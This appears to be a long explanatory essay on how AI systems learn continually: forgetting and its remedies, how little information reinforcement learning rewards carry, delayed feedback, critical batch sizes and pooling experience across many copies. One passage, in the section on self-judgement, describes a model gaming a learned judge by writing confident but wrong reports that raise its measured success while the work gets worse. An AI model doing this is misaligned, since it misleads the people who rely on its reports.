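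If the same machine used several timescales instead, its memories would last while it stored roughly 36 billion others. A person storing one memory a minute would take nearly 70,000 years to store that many, and a machine running 780 times faster would take almost 90 years. Storage limits are therefore unlikely to stop a brain-like machine soon after it reaches human level. Finding a learning rule that uses the storage well when memories overlap, as they do in real life, is a harder problem.

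### The hippocampus, the cortex and sleep

The brain also divides fast and slow learning between the hippocampus and the cortex. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995, the hippocampus replays an episode to the cortex many times, mixed with older experience. Like alternating between tasks A and B, this mixing leads the cortex to connections that suit both old and new experience.

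Memories in the hippocampus overlap little, which also limits overwriting. If 1 per cent of its neurons are active at once and only connections between two active neurons change, each memory alters 0.01 per cent of the synapses. But each memory also holds less information.

Much of the replay happens during sleep. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton reported that cells in the rat hippocampus that had been active together while the animal explored tended to be active together again when it slept. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues disrupted the bursts of activity that accompany replay, and the rats learned a maze more slowly. This is good evidence that replay helps animals store new memories, but it does not show how much replay protects old ones. A machine might not need to stop working to replay old experience, because it could do so on spare chips.

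### Replay in artificial networks

Replay is the most established remedy for forgetting in artificial networks too. Hou and colleagues describe a recipe for continued pretraining that raises the learning rate again and mixes a small amount of the original text into the new. Trained this way, models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned from new text with almost no drop in performance on the old.

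The main objection to rehearsal is the amount of training it requires. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model has more to rehearse as it gains experience. If a model fully rehearsed every earlier task each time it learned a new one, 100 tasks would take 5,050 rounds of training instead of 100. Rehearsing a fixed-size sample avoids this growth, but each old task's share of the sample shrinks as tasks are added.

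### Changing fewer weights

Another approach protects the weights that earlier tasks rely on. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, estimates how much each weight matters to those tasks and penalises changes to it in proportion. In the three-weight example, it would hold *s* near 2 and let *b* rise to about 8.

Lin and colleagues restrict the changes further. They replaced one layer of a model with 1.3 billion weights by a memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. When the model learns a fact, the training program updates only the 500 slots that score highest on

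share of current use × log(1,001 / (number of background batches that use the slot + 1))

The background is 1,000 batches of ordinary text. A slot that all of them use scores zero, since log(1) is zero, so the program leaves general-purpose slots unchanged.

The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time and checked its score on a separate set of general questions. Updating all the weights reduced that score by 89 per cent, and training a LoRA adapter reduced it by 71 per cent. Sparse memory finetuning reduced it by only 11 per cent, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts. Updating every memory slot the model used still caused severe forgetting, so the choice of slots was important.

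Lin and colleagues added memory layers to their model before pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to already trained models and again finds little forgetting, whereas updating all the weights badly damaged mathematical reasoning. Both experiments mostly taught the models facts, which are easier to store in separate slots than skills that draw on the whole network.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

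Some training methods cause less forgetting without protecting any weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies worked examples. They trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot-control model on picking up a can. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them.

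The reason seems to be that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own answers. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60 per cent of the time, another correct answer 10 per cent, and a wrong answer otherwise. Rewarding both correct answers can shift their probabilities to about 86 and 14 per cent. Copying examples that all use the rarer answer pushes its probability from 10 per cent towards 100. Both methods lead the model to answer correctly, but copying changes it much more.

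Shenfeld and colleagues measured this change with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In a small experiment with digits, KL divergence on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while the measures of weight change explained at most 58 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent. The researchers also constructed examples that required the smallest possible change, and training a model to copy them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Nobody yet knows why a large change on one task damages others, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

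Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, which many tasks lack. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, therefore used self-distillation with worked examples. One copy of the model sees a worked example, and another attempts the task without it. Training moves the second copy's token probabilities towards those of the first. The model still learns from its own attempts, so the changes stay fairly small.

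In one test, a model with 7 billion weights chose the right software tool 42 per cent of the time without an example in its input and every time with one. The researchers then taught a single model three skills in turn: using tools, answering science questions and reasoning about medical cases. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill as it learned the next, but with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined once training moved to the next. Self-distillation depends on the model understanding the example, so it may be less useful for ideas far beyond what the model knows.

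### Nested Learning

Nested Learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed in 2025, is closer to Benna and Fusi's theory. It treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Some parts update after every short stretch of text, while others update much less often and retain knowledge for longer.

Hope is a model built on this principle. With up to 1.3 billion weights, it did somewhat better than standard transformers of similar size on language and reasoning tests, and it handled long texts well. These results suggest that several timescales are useful, but they provide little evidence of how such a model would cope with years of experience.

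### How long the tests lasted

Most experiments measure forgetting or the ability to learn, but not both over a long period.

| Remedy | Largest network tested | Length of test | Old abilities | Ability to keep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting little-used units | 18 layers, for images | thousands of tasks | not the focus | little or no decline |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 1.3 billion weights | 1,000 facts | 11 per cent drop | not measured separately |
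| On-policy reinforcement learning | 7 billion weights | one new task | almost unchanged | not measured |
| Self-distillation | 7 billion weights | three skills | preserved | learned all three |
| Replay within rounding gaps | 8 billion weights | six tasks | at least 92.8 per cent kept | fell by nearly half |

The last row comes from *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which used models whose weights are rounded to 16 possible values. New facts were stored by moving each weight only within the range that rounds to the same value. In a smaller model, replay raised retention of the first task after five later updates from 19.3 to 84.8 per cent. The test with 8 billion weights combined replay with periodic rounding to make more room. The model remembered earlier tasks well, but its recall of newly taught material fell from 76 per cent on the first task to 38 on the last in one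 run, and from 82 to 45 in another. The limited room within each rounding range may explain some of this decline, but the result shows that preventing forgetting does not automatically preserve the ability to learn.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to show a single large network learning varied tasks for months without losing old skills or becoming slower to learn new ones. Loss of plasticity may help explain why a network trained from scratch overtook the ten-month version of OpenAI Five, but OpenAI changed the older network's design so often that the cause is unclear. Cursor's published comparisons do not show how its model changes over many months of live training.

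Developers can also avoid the problem by discarding the old network and training a new one on all the data, old and new. Dohare and colleagues note that this is the usual way to add a lot of data. It is expensive for a large language model, but if Byrnes is right that a brain-like AGI could reach adult level in a couple of weeks, its developers could retrain it often. They would have to keep records of its experience, and the new network would have to learn from those records about as well as the old one learned from the events themselves. Each retraining would also take longer than the last, because there would be more experience to learn from.

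## How much each experience teaches and how long it takes to arrive

Even a network that never forgot anything could learn slowly, because one attempt at a task may teach it very little and the result may take months to arrive. Both limits would apply to a brain-like AGI as well as to a language model.

### The information in success or failure

The less a learner expects an outcome, the more it learns from it. Information theory measures this in bits, and an outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* of them. Suppose a system solves a certain kind of problem 1 per cent of the time. A success carries 6.6 bits but comes only once in a hundred attempts. A failure carries just 0.014 bits, because the system was almost certain to fail anyway. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the average information per attempt:

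H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a learning algorithm told only whether it succeeded can get at most H(p) bits of information on average, where H is the binary entropy. This limit is 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1 per cent, 0.47 bits at 10 per cent and 1 bit at 50 per cent, and it falls again at higher success rates. Self-play works well partly because an equally strong opponent keeps the chance of winning near 50 per cent.

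Seeing the right answer teaches a learner much more than hearing whether its own guess was right. If the learner gave the right answer a 1 per cent chance, seeing it provides 6.6 bits, about 80 times what that feedback would provide on average. In pretraining, the model sees the right answer at every token.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compared how much information models gain per token from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but late in pretraining the next token is predictable enough to carry only about 3. In reinforcement learning, the reasoning models of the time generated more than 10,000 tokens before receiving a single reward, so they gained less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that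 a model might generate a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and a half. At that length, pretraining would provide at least three million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning.

A fixed disadvantage would make each improvement require more resources without making returns diminish. But this disadvantage grows as developers train models on longer tasks. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who points out that a model practising on month-long projects would gain only one bit of information from each.

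Low success rates make the problem worse. Suppose each tenfold rise in a model's success rate takes the same amount of computation. A model that starts at one success in 100,000 attempts needs five such rises to reach 100 per cent, and the first three take place below 1 per cent, where each attempt yields less than 0.08 bits. Dwarkesh Patel has argued that pretraining must first raise the success rate to a reasonable level, and the AI researcher Beren Millidge agrees in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026).

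### Why a few bits can be enough

Millidge was puzzled that reinforcement learning works as well as it does. It often takes a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and even ten updates can produce a strong gain. Each attempt supplies at most one bit, so a thousand updates with 500 attempts each supply at most 500,000 bits, or about 62 kilobytes. By comparison, the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro carry about 12 terabytes at 3 bits per token.

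Millidge's explanation is that most of the information in text is irrelevant to the task, while every bit of reward is relevant. If a pretrained model already contains a million possible approaches, 20 relevant bits are enough to identify the best one, since 2²⁰ is about a million. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves a similar limit for choosing among finished training runs. Picking the best of eight adds at most three bits of information, but this can make a large difference to the score.

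Reinforcement learning works only when the model is already close to what the task requires. An adult knows roughly 12.5 million bits of information about English, so learning the language from success and failure alone would take at least 12.5 million attempts, even at the ideal success rate, which yields one bit per attempt. Developers therefore train a model on examples of similar work before they start reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning provides so little information, Ord expects models to become very good at what they practise but to pick up fewer unplanned skills than they did from text.

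Inefficient learning also costs less per user when many people use the result. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel notes that a student may practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each one. For common tasks, the developer pays for those attempts once and every user benefits. When a model must learn one company's procedures, the cost can't be shared among many users, and the company may not generate enough experience for the model to learn from.

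### Getting more from each attempt

A system can learn more than the limited information in its rewards by working things out for itself. The results of AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games could supply at most 29 million bits, less than 4 megabytes, but its search also worked out better moves from the rules in every position.

Most language models learn from their attempts much more crudely. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, has a model make several attempts at a problem and gives every token in an attempt the same score:

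score = reward for the attempt − average reward for the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, each token in those two gets a score of +0.75 and each token in the others gets −0.25. A failed attempt may contain 50 correct steps and one mistake, but the update makes all 51 steps less likely. Working out which steps contributed to the success or failure is called credit assignment. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing.

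One solution is to reward each step separately, or at least to give partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

Another approach is to predict success before the outcome is known, as AlphaZero does. If a program's estimated chance of winning drops from 60 to 20 per cent after a move, it can identify that move as a likely mistake without waiting for the game to end. A learner can also learn again from old attempts. Both techniques helped earlier programs, but according to Millidge, they have worked less well for language models than simpler methods have. Atari programs could learn from attempts by much older versions of themselves, but training a language model on attempts by even moderately older versions can make it unstable. Millidge suspects that heavily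 trained models are so finely tuned that a small systematic error harms them more than random noise does, though he calls the idea speculative.

Written feedback gives much more information than a pass or fail. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) uses the example of guessing coin flips. Hearing "miss" conveys at most one bit, while hearing that the coin seems to favour tails also helps with later guesses.

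Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turned such feedback into a score for each token. The model attempts a problem and receives feedback, such as an error message from a program. A copy of the model then reads the feedback and reassesses the original attempt:

score of a token = log(probability with feedback ÷ probability without it)

In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback is that the list should not include *n*. The copy lowers the probability of the code that sets the end of the list and leaves most of the rest unchanged. If a token's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, its score is −2.1.

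An 8-billion-weight model trained with this method solved 48.8 per cent of a set of recent programming-contest problems, compared with 41.2 per cent when trained with GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final result with a quarter of the attempts. It still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token scores into one score per attempt, so the content of the feedback helped even without a separate score for each token.

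They also trained the model on single problems that it almost never solved, even in 64 attempts. Their method found solutions with about a third of the attempts that repeated guessing needed. TTT-Discover relied on a score that rose gradually, but here the model could learn from error messages before its first success. But the model has to be good enough to identify its mistakes. A model from an older series, with 1.5 billion weights, did worse with this method than with GRPO.

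Feedback can also improve a model's instructions while its weights stay fixed. In *GEPA* (2025), a language model reads records of earlier attempts and rewrites the instructions. This method scored 38.6 per cent on an instruction-following test after 678 attempts, while GRPO scored 35.9 per cent after 24,000. It did not beat GRPO on contest mathematics. The rewritten instructions may also be too specific to help with new tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), the same method expanded an agent's instructions from 5 lines to 103, many of them about individual tasks, and the longer instructions transferred badly to the next set of tasks.

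### Where self-judgement goes wrong

Self-distillation has done worst on long tasks, where rewards alone provide the least information. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models on contest mathematics. Training each model to imitate a copy of itself that had seen extra information, such as the solution, reduced accuracy by up to 17 per cent in relative terms, and most when the models could reason at length. A copy given the answer has little need to hesitate or double-check, so the training discouraged these habits, which the original model needed. Hübotter and colleagues had welcomed the shorter answers their method produced, but brevity may reduce accuracy on harder problems.

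*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) reports a similar failure with agents that act over many turns, which performed worse after pure self-distillation than before training. The paper's own method, PSP, was the only one tested that consistently beat GRPO, by an average of 1.8 to 6.1 percentage points depending on the model and test. The advantage disappeared when the agents had already trained on examples of the same kind, so PSP mainly helped agents that rarely succeeded on their own.

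Many kinds of work provide neither a right answer nor an error message, so someone has to judge the result. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trains a model to do the judging itself, because an answer may meet some of the user's requirements and miss others. The paper also notes that a model cannot directly manipulate exact checks. A learned judge lacks this advantage. Suppose a judge approves 80 per cent of correct reports but 90 per cent of wrong ones written confidently. Training on its approval would push a model towards confident, wrong reports, and the measured success rate would rise even as the work got worse.

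A judge that shares the model's knowledge adds no new information about the world. Its feedback can help the model apply what it knows more carefully, for example by catching an arithmetic mistake, but it cannot show how many people will buy a new product.

### Waiting for the result

Delay matters most when each round of learning depends on the one before. The table shows how long a series of rounds takes if the learner must wait for each result before its next attempt.

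| Wait for each result | 10 rounds | 50 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 17 hours |
| 5 hours | 2 days | 10 days | 7 months |
| 1 day | 10 days | 7 weeks | 2.7 years |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years | 250 years |

Cursor's live training is in the five-hour row. A business that judges its decisions by quarterly sales is in the last row, and faster chips would not make its sales figures arrive sooner. A learner that needed ten rounds of feedback instead of a thousand would gain far more than one that only thought faster.

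Parallel trials can reduce the number of rounds. A retailer with a thousand shops could try twenty prices at once and compare them after three months, instead of spending five years trying them one at a time. But if the next question depends on the answer, such as how to keep the customers the best price attracted, the retailer has to wait again. Parallel trials also need many separate cases. A reader commenting on Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that thousands of AI copies could pool their experience and learn most jobs faster than a person, even if each copy learned inefficiently. The reader makes an exception for winning a war, because the copies can't each be sent into a different one.

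A simulator removes the wait and lets the learner return to the same starting point repeatedly. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published in June 2026, Patel argues that being able to simulate a task is as important as being able to check the result. Agents had improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at coding, although a program can easily check whether an order went through. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of some software to fix, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can instead build copies of common websites, and Patel expects rapid progress once AI can build them cheaply.

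A learner can also build its own simulator. According to Patel, an Atari-playing program called EfficientZero would probably beat a human beginner after two hours with a new game, because it plays dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one. He suggests that future models could similarly "dream" about their work for a particular user.

Practice in a simulator is only as good as the simulator, which the learner must keep correcting against real results. A program learning an Atari game can get those results within a fraction of a second, but a program practising in a simulated market would have to wait for real customers to react.

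A learner doesn't always have to wait for the final result. The founder of a company sees how customers react long before the annual accounts arrive, and can learn from each wrong prediction. But early signs can mislead. A discount that brings in many subscribers this month may look like a success until most of them cancel next year.

### "The Goodhart Singularity"

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies it to AI systems that improve themselves inside a data centre. Reed expects them to get better and better at the available tests while falling behind in the world outside. The essay warns readers about its "bombastic claims", but its argument is clear:

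- AI systems become good at most things only through practice.
- AI companies lack the data for practising most things, and often nobody has recorded any.
- Better sample efficiency cannot help when there is no relevant data to learn from.
- Simulation cannot fill the gap, because its designers would not know what success looks like or what people will want.
- AI must therefore learn most kinds of work through slow and expensive use in the real economy.

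Reed illustrates the lack of data by asking how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed. Code on the internet is a record of the work itself, but for negotiating a treaty or raising money for a company, there are mostly descriptions and advice. Learning from those is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Reed also cites evidence of Goodhart's law in coding. On one test, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half the solutions that automatic graders accepted.

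The research organisation Forethought answers most of these points in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), without mentioning Reed's essay. It expects AI to take over AI research and then rapidly improve its own software.

Forethought agrees that a trained network is good mainly at what it has practised, but argues that learning algorithms transfer to new tasks much better. For example, AlphaZero's algorithm learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess cannot play Go. Automated AI researchers in a data centre would therefore only need to find an algorithm that learns new jobs as efficiently as people do. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Forethought's Tom Davidson expects this algorithm to be found quickly, since people show that such efficient learning is possible.

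Reed doubts that the researchers could recognise the best algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought proposes developing algorithms on coding and mathematics, then testing them on very different digital tasks, such as specialised accounting software and the game World of Warcraft, as well as a few real jobs. This is a good answer for tasks with quick results, but learning methods do not always transfer. Replay worked for programs that play Atari games but has disappointed with language models, and self-distillation improved short answers but damaged long reasoning. An algorithm that learns well from tasks lasting minutes could fail on projects lasting a year, and finding out would take at least a year.

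Forethought calculates that if a thousand people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience of that job within four months. This would largely fix the lack of recordings of people at work. However, the recordings would show only what people did, not what would have happened if they had acted differently. When a decision takes years to produce results, few recordings would cover both the decision and its results. The recordings are therefore better suited to bringing an AI up to human level than to taking it much further.

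**Simulation.** Reed's strongest argument is that some information does not exist until people act. Customers may not know whether they want a product until they see it, so even a perfect reasoner could not look up the answer. Forethought hopes that simulated work and AI-written examples will reduce the amount of real experience a system needs, but agrees that it will still need some.

**Judging success.** Forethought concedes that better training data will be harder to produce once AI surpasses the human experts who now supply it. But checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and Forethought expects the extra difficulty to slow every stage of progress by about the same proportion. If two stages would have taken four months and one month, they might take six months and six weeks, so progress would still accelerate. This assumes the proportional slowdown stays constant, but it could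 grow if more capable systems take on projects whose results arrive later or are harder to judge.

**Access to the economy.** Companies may refuse to share data that gives them an advantage. Forethought thinks AI developers could pay them well or train a separate system for each company, and that competition would eventually push the remaining companies to share. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid improvement in software. Reed expects the process to be slow but gives no estimate, so the essay is more useful as an objection than as a forecast. Forethought's one-year estimate depends on human-level sample efficiency and a lot of cooperation, and neither is certain.

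Both essays are consistent with a brain-like learner reaching human level in work where results arrive slowly. People learn to run companies from a few dozen quarterly results, helped by everything they observe in between, and a machine with the same sample efficiency could too. Far surpassing the best founders quickly is harder, because one company produces only four quarterly results a year however fast its AI thinks. To learn faster, the AI would need results from many companies at once.

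## How far many copies learning at once can save time

A developer can run a thousand copies of an AI system on different tasks and combine what they learn. Together, the copies gather experience a thousand times faster than one would, but the combined system usually doesn't improve a thousand times faster, because much of what the copies learn is the same and some lessons make sense only after earlier ones.

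### Why averaging stops helping

Ordinary training already combines what many copies of a network learn in parallel. Each chip calculates a gradient from its share of the batch, the chips average their gradients, and every copy makes the same update.

Averaging the gradient over more examples reduces its noise, but the benefit eventually levels off. Suppose the true gradient for one weight is 1, and estimates from single examples have a standard deviation of 10 around it. One example then gives the right direction only 54 per cent of the time. Averaging 100 examples reduces the standard deviation to 1 and raises this to 84 per cent, and with 10,000 examples the direction is almost always right. A million examples would give a more precise gradient but nearly the same update. Further improvement requires applying the update and then measuring a new gradient.

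McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a pair of formulas. To reach a given level of performance with batches of size *B*, a network needs

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

examples = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

*S_min* is the smallest possible number of updates, which would require very large batches. *E_min* is the smallest possible number of examples, which would require very small batches. The critical batch size, *B_crit*, equals E_min / S_min. Above this size, adding more examples to each batch saves little time.

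| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the critical size | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum |
| The critical size | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| 10 times the critical size | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |
| 100 times the critical size | 1.01 × minimum | 101 × minimum |

Increasing the batch from the critical size to ten times that size saves 45 per cent of the training steps but requires 5.5 times as many examples. Increasing it further saves almost no additional steps.

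The formulas fitted most of the experiments well when the researchers tuned the learning rate for each batch size. The critical batch size ranged from 20 examples, for a network that compressed pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million, for the five-player version of Dota 2. McCandlish and colleagues think harder tasks allow larger batches because their examples have less in common, so each one adds more. The critical size also typically grew at least tenfold during training. As a network improves, its gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so finding the right direction takes more examples.

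### How the critical batch size grows

Larger models do not seem to allow larger batches just because of their size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) finds that the critical size depends mainly on the amount of training data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* quotes the fitted formula, in which *D* is the number of training tokens:

B_crit = 17.75 × D^0.47

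For the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro, the formula gives about 40 million tokens, while DeepSeek's batches grew to 94.4 million. If the formula held at that scale, even unlimited batches would have reduced the number of updates by only about 30 per cent. This is a long extrapolation from much smaller models, though.

*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) studied a related quantity, the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of text, D. This batch size grew as D^0.57, so the number of updates grew as D^0.43. Ten times as much text would need batches 3.7 times as large and 2.7 times as many updates. Other published estimates of the exponent imply two to four times as many updates for the same increase in text. Learning from more data therefore takes more sequential updates, even when the developer chooses the best batch size.

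Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size at different stages of training. They continued training copies of a partly trained model with different batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not harm progress. The critical size was close to zero at first, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens. By starting with small batches and doubling the batch size twice, they trained a model with a billion weights to a slightly lower loss with 43 per cent fewer updates.

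The 2018 formulas do not describe every kind of training. Many developers now hold the learning rate steady for most of a run, as DeepSeek did with V4.1-Flash. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that with a steady learning rate, small batches needed less text than large ones early in training but more later. Each target loss had a minimum batch size, which rose as the target fell. A learner that kept a constant learning rate and updated from a single stream of experience might therefore stop improving, because the noise in its updates would keep undoing its progress. More copies would help it learn better as well as faster. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also finds a minimum batch size and a minimum number of steps for models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token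 by token.

The critical size also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, found that Adam, now a standard optimizer, can use much larger batches than plain gradient descent. According to *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), a newer optimizer called Muon can use even larger ones. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports that the optimizer that did best with small batches did worse than another at the largest size tested. A brain-like algorithm would have its own critical size, which nobody can measure yet.

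### Parallel attempts in reinforcement learning

Running more attempts in parallel reduces the number of updates reinforcement learning needs, up to a point. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a language model with 30 billion weights on mathematics problems. Batches of 512 to 8,192 attempts all gave about the same progress per attempt, so a batch 16 times as large needed about a sixteenth of the updates. Batches of 16,384 and 32,768 did not follow this pattern. The researchers had to raise the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, and when they doubled the batch without doing so, the model needed 67 per cent more attempts to reach the same score.

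Even on the same hardware, larger batches reached the target up to 29 per cent sooner with an adjusted learning rate. They saved time because a chip generating text has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, and it can use one read for all the attempts in progress.

The limit came earlier in *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026), whose main experiments used a model with 1.5 billion weights and made eight updates from each batch of attempts. The model needed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many attempts to reach 15 per cent accuracy with batches of 4,096 as with batches of 512, so the eightfold increase in batch size reduced the number of updates by a factor of only 3.4 to 5.7. The estimated critical batch size fell from about 9,000 attempts to 2,000 as the learning rate rose tenfold. With a large batch and a high learning rate, each update moves the weights far in a direction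 that is right only near the starting point, so it overshoots.

Larger batches did not make training more stable either. The researchers turned off a safeguard that limits how much the model can learn from any token whose probability has already changed a lot. Without it, training collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 attempts with both batch sizes, although the large batches had produced only about a tenth as many updates. With the safeguard on, training lasted twice as long before collapsing with small batches and four times as long with large ones.

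Copies also take different amounts of time to finish, so if every copy has to wait for the slowest, much of the hardware sits idle. In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained web-browsing agents in hundreds of sessions that kept running while another part of the system updated the weights. They collected about 3,100 attempts an hour, 2.4 to 2.9 times as many as an earlier system that waited. The agents' experience came from versions of the model up to two updates old, and the training method corrected for the difference. This worked because the delay was short, whereas a copy that returned after months would bring experience from a much older version.

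### Communication between chips

Each update takes a minimum amount of time because the chips have to exchange results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, point out that more chips cannot remove two kinds of waiting. Each batch has to wait for the update from the previous one, and within a batch each layer has to wait for the layer before it. Epoch AI gives a simple formula:

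minimum time per update = 4 × number of layers × delay per message

The factor of 4 comes from two matrix multiplications per layer, each done once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. With 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds per multiplication, an update takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so a three-month run can include at most 1.8 billion updates.

With batches of 4 million tokens and 20 tokens per weight, this delay limits a three-month run to about 2 × 10³¹ operations. Efficiency would start to fall at a much smaller size, about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, because chips would spend more time moving data than calculating. Using the newer formula for critical batch size, Epoch AI put that point at about 3 × 10³⁰. V4-Pro's pretraining took only about 10²⁵ operations. The 447,000 updates of V4.1-Flash would take about half an hour at 4.3 milliseconds each, so this delay doesn't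 explain why current runs last for weeks.

### Compressing a childhood

These limits give a rough test of the idea that a brain-like learner could fit a 30-year childhood into two weeks. Two weeks allow 280 million updates of 4.3 milliseconds each. Thirty years include about 630 million waking seconds, so each update would have to cover at least 2.3 seconds of experience. This would be a serious limit only if the learner had to update its weights more often. A system small enough to run on one chip could update faster because it would not have to send messages to other chips.

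How much the copies themselves could help is less certain. A commenter on Byrnes's 2021 essay about the lifetime anchor argued that harder sets of tasks allow larger batches, so a general AI practising on games, text, video and many other tasks at once could use almost any number of chips. The commenter cited an image classifier that needed 3,000 updates when every batch contained the whole dataset, compared with 117,000 with ordinary batches. If a childhood's worth of learning could be shortened by the same factor of 39, the learner would have to run only 20 times faster than a person to finish in two weeks.

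The experiments by McCandlish and colleagues support the commenter's general point. But the image classifier is weak evidence about how children learn, because a child needs some lessons before others and a network can be trained on photographs in any order.

Byrnes replied by imagining ten copies of a model with the abilities of an eight-year-old, which spend an hour apart. One reads a book about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, and a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality. Byrnes asked whether a single model could then have everything the ten copies learned, as if it had done all ten things in turn. Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would be useful, but did not know whether it could reduce thirty years to fifteen, five or two. The commenter noted that animals provide no evidence, because they cannot split into copies and merge again.

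In the 2018 formulas, the time saved depends on the critical number of copies. Suppose the formulas applied to whole lives and that number were 19. With 19 copies, each would then need three years of experience instead of thirty, for a total of 57 years. To finish in two weeks, they would have to run 78 times faster than a person, whereas a single copy would have to run 780 times faster. Even with an unlimited number of copies, each would need 18 months of experience, and only faster hardware or a better algorithm could shorten the process further. The critical number might also be low in the earliest months, as it was at the start of training in Merrill's experiments.

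### One model learning every job

In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a different use for copies. Copies of one AI would work throughout the economy, learn on the job and combine what they learn. A single model would in effect be learning every job in the world, and might soon amount to a superintelligence without better algorithms.

This arrangement would produce breadth faster than depth. If a thousand copies each worked in a different job for a year, the model would gain a year's experience in each job. No person has that range, and the model could use methods from one field to solve problems in another. But in any single job, it might be no better than a capable person with a year's experience. If all thousand copies did the same job, they would gather a thousand years of experience in a year, but each additional year of experience would teach the model less,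 and the copies would still have to wait for results that are slow to arrive.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that progress might not be rapid if efficient learning takes a lot of computation. Training runs already use more computation than a human lifetime of learning, so an algorithm that matched the best human learners in both sample efficiency and computation would produce a vastly superhuman system almost immediately. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it learns that efficiently, by using tricks such as learning from far more data than people do.

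### Combining what copies learn

The simplest way to pool experience is to record what every copy does and train one model on all the records. Cursor does something like this with its customers' sessions. Copies that have already changed their own weights can also combine the changes directly:

new shared weights = old shared weights + step size × average change

Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced this approach in 2016 as federated learning. Each phone trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses the same method with groups of chips. In their main experiment, eight groups made 500 updates each before combining their changes. The resulting language model was as good as one trained by groups that communicated after every update. DiLoCo reduces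 the number of messages, but each group still has to make its updates one after another.

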